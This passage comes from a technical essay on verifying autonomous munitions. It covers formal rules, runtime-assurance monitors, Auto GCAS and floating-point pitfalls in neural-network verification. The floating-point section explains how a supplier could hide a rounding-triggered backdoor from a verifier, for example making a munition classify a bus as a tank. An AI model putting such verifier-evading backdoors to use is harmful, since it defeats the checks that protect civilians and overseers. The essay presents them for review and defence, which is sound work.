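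The details of timing are easy to get wrong, even for people. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, wrote formal rules for a language-model agent that arranges medical evacuations. One of them is, roughly:

launch ⇒ (clearance within the last W minutes) and (launch authority within the last W minutes)

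Without the time limit W, a clearance from yesterday would satisfy the rule. The paper also describes a problem that arises when one action makes several facts true at once. If the checking software gives each fact its own time step, every time limit in the rules becomes inaccurate, with no error message. The paper's system checks each action just before it takes effect rather than proving the rules in advance, and the evidence that it works comes from simulations.

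### When "confirmed" is wrong

Every proof about the decision layer treats "confirmed" as a yes-or-no signal. Like the proofs about flight, the 64-state proof stays valid even if the recognition network has mistaken a bus for a tank, in which case the munition obeys the rule exactly and kills the passengers. Similarly, a developer might use AJPF to prove that a robot will eventually *believe* it has reached its goal, but this doesn't prove that the belief will be true.

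A developer could respond by making the rule for "confirmed" stricter. The rule might require a score above the threshold in ten consecutive pictures, and a model checker can prove that the software counts them correctly. But at ten pictures a second, the munition flies only 50 metres while taking them, and a bus that looks like a tank in low sun will probably still look like one. Views from different directions are better evidence. The drone that Diller and colleagues tested must label an object consistently from several viewpoints before it engages. How much this helps depends on how often the network makes the same mistake from different viewpoints, which cannot be established by a proof about the rules.

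The developer might also add a second sensor. Suppose the camera mistakes one vehicle in 100 for a target, and so does an infrared sensor. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about one vehicle in 10,000. A munition that passes 99 vehicles it should leave alone on each mission would then wrongly confirm a target in about one mission in 100. If the infrared sensor shares a tenth of the camera's mistakes, that rises to about one mission in ten. A tractor with steel plates and a hot engine could well fool both sensors.

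The strongest safeguard is to have a human confirm each target. The model checker can then prove that the munition never releases without the operator's confirmation, and the operator may notice what the network missed. The munition would probably also count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. But the operator adds little with only a few seconds to look at the same picture the network used, with a box already drawn around the "tank". Confirmation is much more useful if the operator has footage from another aircraft and can keep the munition circling for a minute.

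Human confirmation also needs a more careful model. Suppose the operator confirms a tank, the munition loses it in smoke and then starts tracking a bus. If "confirmed" is still set to yes, the munition may fire at the bus. The model therefore has to record which vehicle the operator confirmed and which one the munition is tracking. With one tank and one bus, the model has 192 states, and the rule becomes "release only if the two are the same vehicle". If a design doesn't distinguish the confirmed vehicle from the tracked one, the model checker finds the fault immediately. Whether the tracking software can detect the change of vehicle is again a question about recognition.

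The human reply is the best of these, as long as the operator has independent evidence and enough time. It also depends on a radio link, so an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack, and commanders would be tempted to ask for an exception when the link fails. The reviewer should examine that exception most closely.

### Conflicting, incomplete and changing rules

Orders can contradict each other. Suppose one tells the munition to engage any enemy tank on a bridge, and another forbids firing within 300 metres of a hospital that stands 200 metres from the bridge. No program can obey both when a tank is on the bridge, so the model checker will return a counterexample whatever the developer writes, revealing the conflict before launch. Arkin's governor would hold fire, because it lets prohibitions override obligations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes running military rules as machine-checked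 clauses. Commanders could require that several officers' separate legal checks all allow an attack, so any disagreement would also prevent it.

Some designs weigh the considerations against each other instead. In the test case of *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), a weapon becomes more likely to engage as the value of protecting its own side rises. Such a design would be harder to check, because a large enough military value might outweigh any objection unless the developer adds a fixed limit.

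Conflicts can also be hidden in rules that look compatible. In the model by Zurek and colleagues, an attack must have the highest product of advantage and civilian score, and must also meet the commander's minimum advantage. Take two attacks that pass all the other tests, and a minimum advantage of 4:

| Attack | Advantage | Civilian score | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 18 | Fails the commander's minimum |
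| B | 5 | 3 | 15 | Fails because A has a higher product |

The rules leave neither attack available, although Kwik and colleagues accept that a commander may choose a more reasonable option when minimising harm would sacrifice too much advantage. This mistake is on the safe side because it stops the weapon from firing. A developer could find it by using the model checker to test whether a useless option can ever rule out a useful one.

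Missing rules are harder to find because the model checker explores only states built from the signals it has been given. The munition's four signals include nothing about schools or surrendering crews, so the proof would be the same if there were a school next to every tank. Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point raises a related concern in *LAWS and the Law* (2024), which counts the need for "global reasoning" among the main obstacles to machines that follow the laws of war.

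A model checker can find gaps among the listed signals, especially when a sensor fails. If the radio is jammed, no abort arrives, so the munition's rule permits it to fire. Kekatos and colleagues treat any statement about a missing object as false. For the munition, that would be safe when the statement is "the target is inside the area", because a lost position would block the release, but dangerous when it is "a person is beside the vehicle", because the rule would take a failed sensor to mean that nobody was there. A safer rule requires a working sensor that has found the area clear and a working link with no abort. The developer can also give each signal a third value, "unknown", and prove that the munition never releases when any signal has that value. This increases the model from 64 states to 324.

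Rules also change during a campaign. If the boundary of the area and the length of the time window are variables in the model, the proof covers every value a commander might enter. A new rule needs a new proof, which takes a computer less than a second for a model this small. Most of the delay comes from translating the order into logic and having a lawyer check it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that a legal officer review every mission plan as a clause, but leaves the application to lethal weapons to a later paper.

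Changing an order while the munition is in the air can recreate the abort gap. If the commander adds a no-strike zone after the munition has checked its target against the old list, the munition can strike inside the new zone unless the firing program reads the current list in the same step in which it fires. Such a strike can happen even though the proof for the old list is still correct.

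## Adding a monitor and a proven fallback

The steering network is much harder to verify than the firing program, but engineers can leave it unverified and use a method called runtime assurance. A small, verified program monitors the munition in flight and takes control from the network when the munition nears a limit.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea owes most to the computer scientist Lui Sha, who worked on it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) deals with industrial computers that have to stay dependable while their software changes. Sha made the general argument for the design, known as the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, describes the architecture as combining two algorithms so that the system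 keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose a company has a fast new sorting program that it does not trust. A short program checks whether the result is in order and contains all the original items. If the result fails, the company sorts the items again with bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to verify. The final list is always correct, whatever the new program does. Sha points out that this would be true even if a person did the sorting instead of the new program.

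Flying is harder to safeguard than sorting because a wrong turn can't be discarded and redone like a wrong sort. The runtime monitor has to switch to the verified fallback while the fallback can still keep the munition from crossing a limit.

### When the network may keep control

A vehicle can be within a limit and still be certain to break it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot brake in time. A car that can brake at a rate *a* is safe at distance *d* from the wall only if its speed *v* satisfies *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

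Let S be the set of states from which the fallback, if it took over immediately, would keep the limit for the rest of the flight. Let R(x) be the reachable set from the current state x up to the monitor's next check, allowing for any command the network might give and any disturbance within stated bounds. The network may keep control only if

R(x) ⊆ S

The fallback takes over immediately if, before the next check, the munition could reach any state from which the fallback could no longer keep it within the limit.

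The proof goes check by check, starting with the munition in S. If the condition holds at a check, the munition will still be in S at the next one. If the condition fails, the fallback takes over while the munition is still in S, as the previous check guaranteed. The munition therefore never breaks the limit.

Nothing in this argument refers to the network's weights, so the network could have 300 units or a billion parameters. Hobbs and colleagues, several of whom have worked on this for the US Air Force, note that the proof gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex. Changing the controller does not invalidate the proof either. The developer instead has to prove three smaller things:

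- From every state in S, the fallback keeps the limit.
- The monitor hands over control whenever the condition fails.
- The time between checks never exceeds the stated maximum.

The simplest monitors, including the one in Hobbs and colleagues' basic algorithm, check only the network's latest command. They predict the state the command would put the vehicle in and allow the command if that state is in S. This interferes less than considering every possible command, but it relies on an accurate prediction of the next state. Some monitors calculate S before the flight. Others simulate the fallback from the predicted state at every check, which needs more computing in flight but handles complicated limits better.

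### Keeping the munition inside its area

Suppose the monitor checks the example munition's position every 0.2 seconds. At 50 metres per second, the munition can fly 10 metres towards the boundary between checks. The fallback is a hard turn, which takes the munition up to 150 metres further before it is flying parallel to the boundary. The position estimate can be wrong by 20 metres. The monitor therefore has to act when the estimated distance to the boundary falls below

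10 + 150 + 20 = 180 metres

If the estimate is exactly 180 metres at one check, the true distance is at least 160 metres then and at least 150 metres at the next check, which still leaves enough room for the turn.

The 180-metre distance depends on speed and wind, as the next table shows for a munition heading straight at the boundary. At the same bank angle, the distance needed to turn grows with the square of the speed.

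| Conditions | Flown between checks | Turn | Navigation error | Monitor acts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s, still air | 10 m | 150 m | 20 m | 180 m |
| 60 m/s, still air | 12 m | about 216 m | 20 m | about 250 m |
| 50 m/s, with a 10 m/s wind towards the boundary | 12 m | about 200 m | 20 m | about 230 m |

If the network can gain speed by diving, a monitor that assumes 50 metres per second will act too late.

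The monitor also has to act earlier near corners. A munition flying diagonally into the corner of a square area has to turn towards one of the edges, and a circular turn would take it about 256 metres closer to that edge. With the other allowances, the monitor has to act about 280 metres from the two edges. A developer could prove that the 180-metre rule works for a straight boundary and still field a munition that leaves through the corners. Simulating the turn against the whole boundary would avoid this mistake.

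Once the munition has turned, it has to stay inside the area. If it flew straight back, it would eventually cross the opposite edge, so the fallback should circle. It should also correct for wind, because a wind of 10 metres per second would otherwise move the circle 600 metres in a minute. Before the battery runs out, the fallback has to disarm the warhead and land inside the area.

The safety margin, a 180-metre strip, takes up 17 per cent of a square search area with 4-kilometre sides and 59 per cent of one with 1-kilometre sides.

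### Ground-collision avoidance on fighters

The best in-service evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on US Air Force F-16s since late 2014. The unverified controller is a human pilot, who may black out or lose track of the ground. The monitor predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

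In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted at the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system with Lockheed Martin. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into the ground and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS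 For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israeli F-16s will also get it, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

These saves are impressive, but counting them does not give a success rate, because the count leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily. No public count of either appears to exist, and the 98 per cent figure comes from the developer.

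Hobbs and colleagues list preventing collisions as the design's third priority, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere", and say that this order proved critical to getting the system accepted. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. A pilot in one study thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

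In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention becomes a nuisance. The researchers concluded that the system should act less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

### Flights on the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to test autonomous flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024, covering 14 test scenarios. Their system, Guardrails, had Air Force funding. Instead of switching from one controller to the other, it blends them:

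command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. λ rises to 1 at the edge of S, where the fallback has complete control. The fallback is a level 180-degree turn.

When a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and behind a boundary line, including in a ten-minute test with several attempts. They also had to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, but the aircraft exceeded that limit by fractions of a g. The real aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the simplified model did. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model.

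The flights provide less evidence about neural networks, because a human was at the controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* presents the system as suitable for AI pilots, and the theorem applies to any pilot, human or artificial, whose commands don't jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. An ordinary ReLU steering network meets that condition, but a network that picks one of a few fixed commands, as the ACAS Xu networks do, does not.

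Learned controllers have flown the X-62A VISTA, including in dogfights for a DARPA programme. Edwards Air Force Base describes a human safeguard, in which safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently. They never had to during the dogfights. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (February 2026) relayed a report that AI aboard the aircraft had evaded a simulated missile. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that VISTA does not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

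Most tests that combine a learned controller with an automatic safety layer have been run in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated test on a detailed model of the X-62A, with a neural network trained by trial and error as the main controller. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2025 study that Hobbs co-wrote on how long space processors take to run learned controllers and their safety layers. That time matters for a small munition too, because each extra tenth of a second between checks adds 5 metres to the margin.

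### What a monitor can measure

A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can measure how close the munition is to breaking it.

| Limit | What the monitor measures | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | Estimated position | Turn back and circle |
| Search time | Clock | Disarm and land inside the area |
| Altitude | Altimeter reading | Level off |
| Contact with the operator | Time since the last message | Break off and circle |
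| No attack on civilians | Nothing on board measures this | None that a monitor could trigger reliably |

Monitoring contact with the operator also closes the gap that a jammed radio leaves in the firing rule. The operator's station could send a signed message every half second, and the monitor could break off any attack after two seconds without one. Jamming could then leave an attack unsupervised for at most two seconds.

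The last row differs from the others because a monitor that detects civilian vehicles would need to recognise vehicles, which is the task the unverified network already performs. A second recognition network could act as a monitor and may well prevent some mistakes, but nobody could prove that it catches them all. The sorting example works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it, whereas checking whether a vehicle is a lawful target is about as hard as making the original decision.

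Runtime assurance can therefore guarantee where and when the munition attacks, but not that it attacks the right thing.

Even when the limits can be measured, the fallback may keep the vehicle safe but make its task impossible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that existing safety filters mainly prevent collisions and similar dangers, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission. For the munition, such a check could prevent a search pattern that would leave too little battery for a safe landing.

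### The last point at which an abort works

A fallback needs a safe state that it can still reach. As the munition closes on a vehicle, it eventually can no longer turn away in time. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "inevitable collision states" for the equivalent states of a car heading towards a wall.

Suppose an abort takes 0.2 seconds to take effect, after which the munition turns in a circle with a radius of 150 metres. To pass a vehicle at a sideways distance of m metres, it needs about √(300m − m²) metres of forward flight.

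| Sideways distance needed | Forward flight in the turn | Latest abort before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 54 m | 1.3 seconds |
| 25 m | 83 m | 1.9 seconds |
| 50 m | 112 m | 2.4 seconds |

The operator also needs time to react. If noticing a bus and pressing the button takes two seconds, the bus has to appear on the screen at least 3.3 seconds before impact, when the munition is 164 metres away, for a 10-metre miss. In an eight-second attack from 400 metres, the operator can respond in time only to what appears in the first 4.7 seconds.

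Turning too late can make matters worse. An abort one second before impact moves the munition about 5 metres sideways, which could be enough to miss a tank and hit the car next to it. After the last useful moment for turning, the fallback should disarm the warhead and hold its course. Disarming works until release, but the airframe still hits the vehicle at 180 kilometres per hour and may leave an unexploded warhead in the road.

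The reviewer should ask for the last abort time for each kind of fallback, and the instructions for use should state these times. A commander who relies on the operator to spot civilians needs to know when it is too late to abort.

### When holding fire is dangerous

When the example munition breaks off an attack, usually the only loss is a missed opportunity. A weapon that defends a ship against missiles has no such fallback, because holding fire may let a missile hit the ship. If a missile appears 6 kilometres away at 300 metres per second, the crew has 20 seconds. A monitor that stops the weapon for five seconds to recheck the target uses a quarter of that time.

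Suppose the monitor wrongly blocks fire against one missile in 100. If ten missiles attack and the errors are independent, the chance that it blocks at least one necessary shot is nearly 10 per cent. A looser monitor would block fewer shots but might let the weapon shoot down an airliner. No fallback state avoids both risks, so the developer can't prove the fallback safe and the reviewer has to weigh two error rates.

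Hobbs and colleagues similarly compare lift doors with fighter aircraft. A lift door should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way, because people can take the stairs if it keeps doing so. Auto GCAS on a fighter has to keep false alarms very rare. Like the lift, the example munition can tolerate more false alarms than the ship's defences can.

### Faults in the monitor and needless interventions

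A monitor is also software, and Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?". But the monitor is much smaller than the system it checks. The 180-metre rule is a single comparison, and a model checker or a careful engineer can verify the switching program around it.

Faults in the hardware and data the monitor depends on are harder to exclude. If the monitor and the network share a processor, one crash could disable both. If they share a position estimate, false satellite-navigation signals could give both a wrong position. The developer can run the monitor on its own processor, require each component to send regular status signals, and reject readings that jump by an impossible amount. These measures help, but the proof still assumes that the position error stays below 20 metres.

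The designers of Auto GCAS chose to disable the system when a supporting subsystem fails. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the navigation system is broken, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An alert pilot can fly without Auto GCAS. The example munition has no pilot, so if its position sensor fails, it should disarm rather than switch off the monitor and let the network continue. It should then land as soon as it can, because the fallback cannot locate the boundary without a position estimate.

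Needless interventions are less dangerous but common. In Singletary and colleagues' tests, Guardrails began to act relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. A simple switch can cause a similar problem if it returns control as soon as the munition is back in the safe region, because the network may steer it straight toward the boundary again. Letting the fallback finish its turn before returning control reduces the switching but leaves the network less time to search.

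In a 1-kilometre square, a munition whose network ignored the boundary and flew straight would cross the central part in about 13 seconds, then spend about nine seconds in the fallback's 180-degree turn, so the fallback would be flying more than 40 per cent of the time. The munition would stay inside the area but search it badly, and a commander might respond by drawing a larger area than the attack needs. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. They also advise against using it where a simple controller could do the job, because it adds components that can fail or be attacked. If a conventional autopilot can fly the search pattern well enough, the developer may not need a steering network.

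Operators may also want to switch the monitor off. Pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could turn it off, and that option was reasonable for a system that protects the pilot's own life. The munition's monitor, however, protects people outside the area, who have no say in whether it stays on. If the legal approval relies on the area limit, the reviewer should find out who can disable the monitor or shorten its 180-metre margin, and make the approval conditional on no one doing either.

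## Comparing the proof's assumptions with the fielded weapon

The monitor's 180-metre margin is wide enough only if the munition flies at 50 metres per second in still air, the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, and the position estimate is never off by more than 20 metres. Proofs about the networks depend on similar assumptions. Developers write some of these into the specification, but others are built into the verifier, and developers may not know about them.

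A reviewer should ask for a full list of the proof's assumptions. For each one, the developer should be able to explain how to check it and what an operator would see or a flight log would record if it were false.

### The environment

The proof that the munition stays in its corridor assumes that wind and other errors move it by at most 0.2 at each step, on a scale where the center is 0 and the edge is 1. The munition can check this assumption in flight by comparing its position with the model's prediction. If its deviation is 0.6, the steering should halve that to 0.3, and the assumed wind can then leave it anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. If the next reading is 0.7, something has pushed it by 0.4. The munition is still inside the corridor, but the proof no longer covers it, so a fallback proved for stronger wind should take over.

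The same comparison can catch a bent wing or a wrong battery weight, because each makes the aircraft move differently from the model. But it detects the difference only after the aircraft has moved. A munition at 0.95 that meets a gust of 0.6 is at 1.075 before any check can respond, so the margin has to allow for one unexpected disturbance.

Errors in the terrain map are harder to notice. If the munition subtracts the map's ground height from its own altitude, a wrong map produces a plausible but wrong height above ground. A radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground, would reveal the error.

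The number of vehicles present is also an assumption. If a network mistakes one in 1,900 non-target vehicles for a target, about 95 per cent of its flags are correct when each mission includes one lawful target and 99 other vehicles. If the fighting has pushed traffic into the area and there are 990 other vehicles, only about two in three flags are correct. If the target has left, every flag is wrong. Reconnaissance shortly before launch is the best check. The munition can also count the vehicles it meets and break off the attack if the count exceeds a set number.

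### The sensors

If a rough truck ride turns the camera by one degree, a vehicle 400 metres away appears about 7 metres from its true position, which breaks a contract that allows 5 metres. At 100 metres the error is under 2 metres, so a parked vehicle seems to move as the munition approaches, and the software can check for this movement. Mud or a crack on the lens marks the same pixels in every picture. Noise is easy to measure by comparing successive pictures of the same scene.

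False satellite-navigation signals are more dangerous because an enemy can shape them to look normal. A monitor that rejects impossible jumps won't detect an error that grows by a metre each second, and that error reaches the 20-metre allowance in 20 seconds. Inertial sensors, which measure the munition's acceleration and rotation, need no outside signal, so a growing gap between the inertial and satellite positions is a warning. But inertial estimates drift too, and an enemy who shifts the false signal slowly can keep the gap within the expected drift. Where such interference is likely, the developer needs a third source of position, such as matching camera pictures to a map, before claiming any limit on the position error.

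Ordinary software between the sensor and the network resizes pictures and scales numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting problem the embedding gap. A developer who wants a theorem about the whole program has to prove that the network has some property, that the network together with this conversion software has the property in real units, and that the whole program is therefore safe. Most verifiers handle only the first of these proofs.

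A developer might prove that the steering network turns inwards for every heading in a range given in degrees, while the fielded software supplies headings in radians. The theorem would be correct but would not apply to the fielded weapon. Developers can find such a fault by recording raw sensor data in flight, running it through both the fielded software and the version used for the proof, and comparing the results. Differences in how cameras and software process images can matter a good deal. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 6 per cent difference in accuracy over a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

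### A clock at Dhahran

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round. The best-known military failure caused by rounding shows how an unstated assumption can go wrong, though it did not involve a neural network.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, attributes the failure to the way the system converted time. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the software converted the count to seconds using only 24-bit registers.

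One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. It begins 0.000110011 and the pattern never ends. Cutting it off in the Patriot's registers made it too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The radar used the predicted position to choose a small region of sky, the range gate, and ignored everything outside it. GAO calculated how far the gate moved from the target:

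| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

Beyond about 20 hours the target was outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Patriot's designers expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at each site, too short a time for the rounding to cause harm. In the Gulf, crews kept batteries in fixed positions for days. American commanders could have fitted external data recorders but feared they might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and on 11 February they gave the US Army data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Army released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very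 long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system every few hours would have reset the clock, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

The same arithmetic would make the example munition's clock lose less than a thousandth of a second in a ten-minute search. If a crew left the munition switched on in its launcher for 30 days, the clock would be about 2.5 seconds slow. A search window set to end at a fixed time of day would then close about 2.5 seconds late, and the munition could fly another 124 metres before it closed. A reviewer should ask how long the munition may stay powered before launch and state that limit in hours in the instructions.

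### Rounding in neural networks

Most neural networks run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven decimal digits and rounds after every operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In this format 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1.

Most verifiers ignore floating-point rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA among the tools that assume exact real numbers, both for the network and for their own calculations. These are separate problems, because a verifier can round its own bounds outwards, as PyRAT does, and still prove a theorem about a network that computes slightly different numbers from the one in the weapon.

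Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, first showed that this produces false certificates. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and searched in three steps:

1. Dim a test picture until the verifier can only just prove that its label is robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the picture in the norm ball that comes closest to changing the label.
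3. Change patches of that picture at random by about 0.0000002 until rounding in the real network tips it over.

The result is a picture inside the ball that the network labels differently, even though the verifier certified that no such picture exists. Jia and Rinard found such pictures for five implementations of the same kind of layer on ordinary processors and graphics chips. Each implementation rounds differently, so the search has to treat each one separately.

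A supplier who designs the network has far more freedom to exploit rounding errors than an enemy, who would need a picture that is exactly right in the seventh digit. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with a unit that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is an enormous number. The answer is 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds the 1 to ω first, because the 1 is lost in rounding. The researchers assumed that the network would add the 1 last and get 1, but the verifier's solver lost the 1. They tried 500 random settings with 17 values of ω on three solvers, and the verifier missed the network's real behaviour every time.

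Zombori and colleagues used this unit as a switch for a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. When the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network can produce any output its designer chooses. Otherwise it behaves normally, and the verifier analyses it as if the backdoor were absent. A weight as large as ω would look odd on inspection, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 extra layers with more ordinary weights, and the verifier still missed the backdoor in nearly every case. In the example munition, a bright spot in one corner of the picture could make the network classify any bus as a "tracked armoured vehicle". Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

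In a later attack by Szász and colleagues, as Murray describes it, the trigger is a property of the computer, such as its order of addition or its precision, and no special picture is needed. A network with this kind of backdoor could pass its tests and proofs on the developer's machines and behave differently on the munition's chip. The car-parts manufacturer Continental (2026) reports in slides that a project team has built a verifier that covers every order of addition and can catch these backdoors. In February the team was still preparing the work for publication.

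### A certificate that counts the rounding

Murray tested whether ordinary rounding matters as well as sabotage. He used three image networks and a certifier that another team had formally verified. The certifier calculates L, the most that the gap between two scores can change per unit of distance between pictures. It certifies a picture for radius ε if

gap > L × ε

Rounding errors produced false certificates, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the normal radii, Murray searched for ordinary stored pictures that broke a certificate and found none. Rounding is therefore probably one of a reviewer's smaller concerns for an honestly trained network in 32-bit arithmetic.

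Murray then changed the weights to add a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract it again in the next layer. In exact arithmetic these changes cancel, so the certificates stay the same. But near a million, 32-bit numbers are a sixteenth apart, so a signal of 0.3 comes back as 0.3125. The altered digit-reading network still labelled 98.33 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. With the same change, he found counterexamples to 204 certificates on a clothing data set and 370 on CIFAR-10. His search could have missed others.

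His remedy is to require a larger gap:

gap > L × ε + E

Here E is a proved limit on how much rounding can change the gap anywhere in the ball. Suppose the gap is 0.5, L is 1 and ε is 0.3. The old rule certifies the picture. If E is 0.25, the new rule requires a gap of more than 0.55 and rejects the picture. On the sabotaged networks, E is so large that the new certifier rejects every picture, including the ones Murray had broken.

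The number of certificates lost varies among ordinary networks. Measuring a run in higher precision can reduce E and recover some of them (last column).

| Test pictures | Certified accuracy, ignoring rounding | Counting rounding | Counting rounding, with a measured run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

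ERAN, the only other public tool Murray knows of that accounts for rounding error on networks this size, did much worse on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy fell from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent, in a configuration that underestimates that error.

Neither tool certified any images in 16-bit arithmetic. This matters for small munitions, which may use low-precision chips to save power and weight. Murray's networks are also simpler than an object detector. A theorem prover has checked his mathematics, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified.

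### Answers within a tolerance

The 2026 verification competition allowed for rounding when it checked counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers ran each counterexample on fixed reference software. The input had to fit the specification exactly, but the output could fall short of a violation by up to 0.0001. A tool that submitted such a near miss still earned full points, but the organisers did not use the near miss to penalise another tool that had reported a proof.

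Suppose the specification is that no bus in some set scores 0.9 or more for "tracked armoured vehicle". One tool finds a bus that scores 0.89995 on the reference software, and another reports a proof that the specification holds. Both tools earn 10 points. This is fair in a contest, but the munition's software either counts the bus as a target or does not, depending on whether its score reaches 0.9.

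The developer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property, for example that no bus scores 0.899 or more, which leaves a margin of 0.001. The developer then has to show that the munition's scores differ from the exact ones by no more than 0.001 for every picture in the set. Comparing scores on a sample of pictures supports this claim but does not prove it.

### The compiler and the chip

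A verifier reads a file that lists the network's layers and weights. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the usual file format does not record the order in which to add numbers. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, and software libraries may merge layers to save time or choose a different method for the same layer from one run to the next. The file therefore only partly describes the program that the weapon runs.

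One answer is to verify that program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this matters. Some networks use the function x/(1 + |x|) in place of S-shaped functions called sigmoids because it needs less computation. In exact arithmetic the function never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it can. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, and an input about 0.000003 larger gives 0.93749994. Any proof that relied on the function never falling would be false for the real code.

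Eight leading software verifiers, tested on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers, were right in 11 per cent of cases on average and wrong in 3 per cent, and gave no verdict in the rest. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters. A developer could reasonably try these tools on part of the steering network, but they are not ready for the recognition network.

Testing on the actual chip is more practical. The developer stores some reference pictures with their expected scores, and the munition runs them each time it powers up. A difference in the seventh digit is normal, but one in the second digit means that the chip, the library or the stored weights differ from what the developer verified. This check takes a few seconds and could also reveal memory damage. It won't find a backdoor that only a special picture triggers.

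*TAO* (2025) mentions a tool called FPRev that works out the order in which a given chip and library add numbers, which would let a developer verify the network for that order. The developer could also run the network in integers, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no total overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest this to avoid floating-point trouble. But converting a network to integers changes its weights, so the developer has to verify the integer version.

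### Experience with verified software

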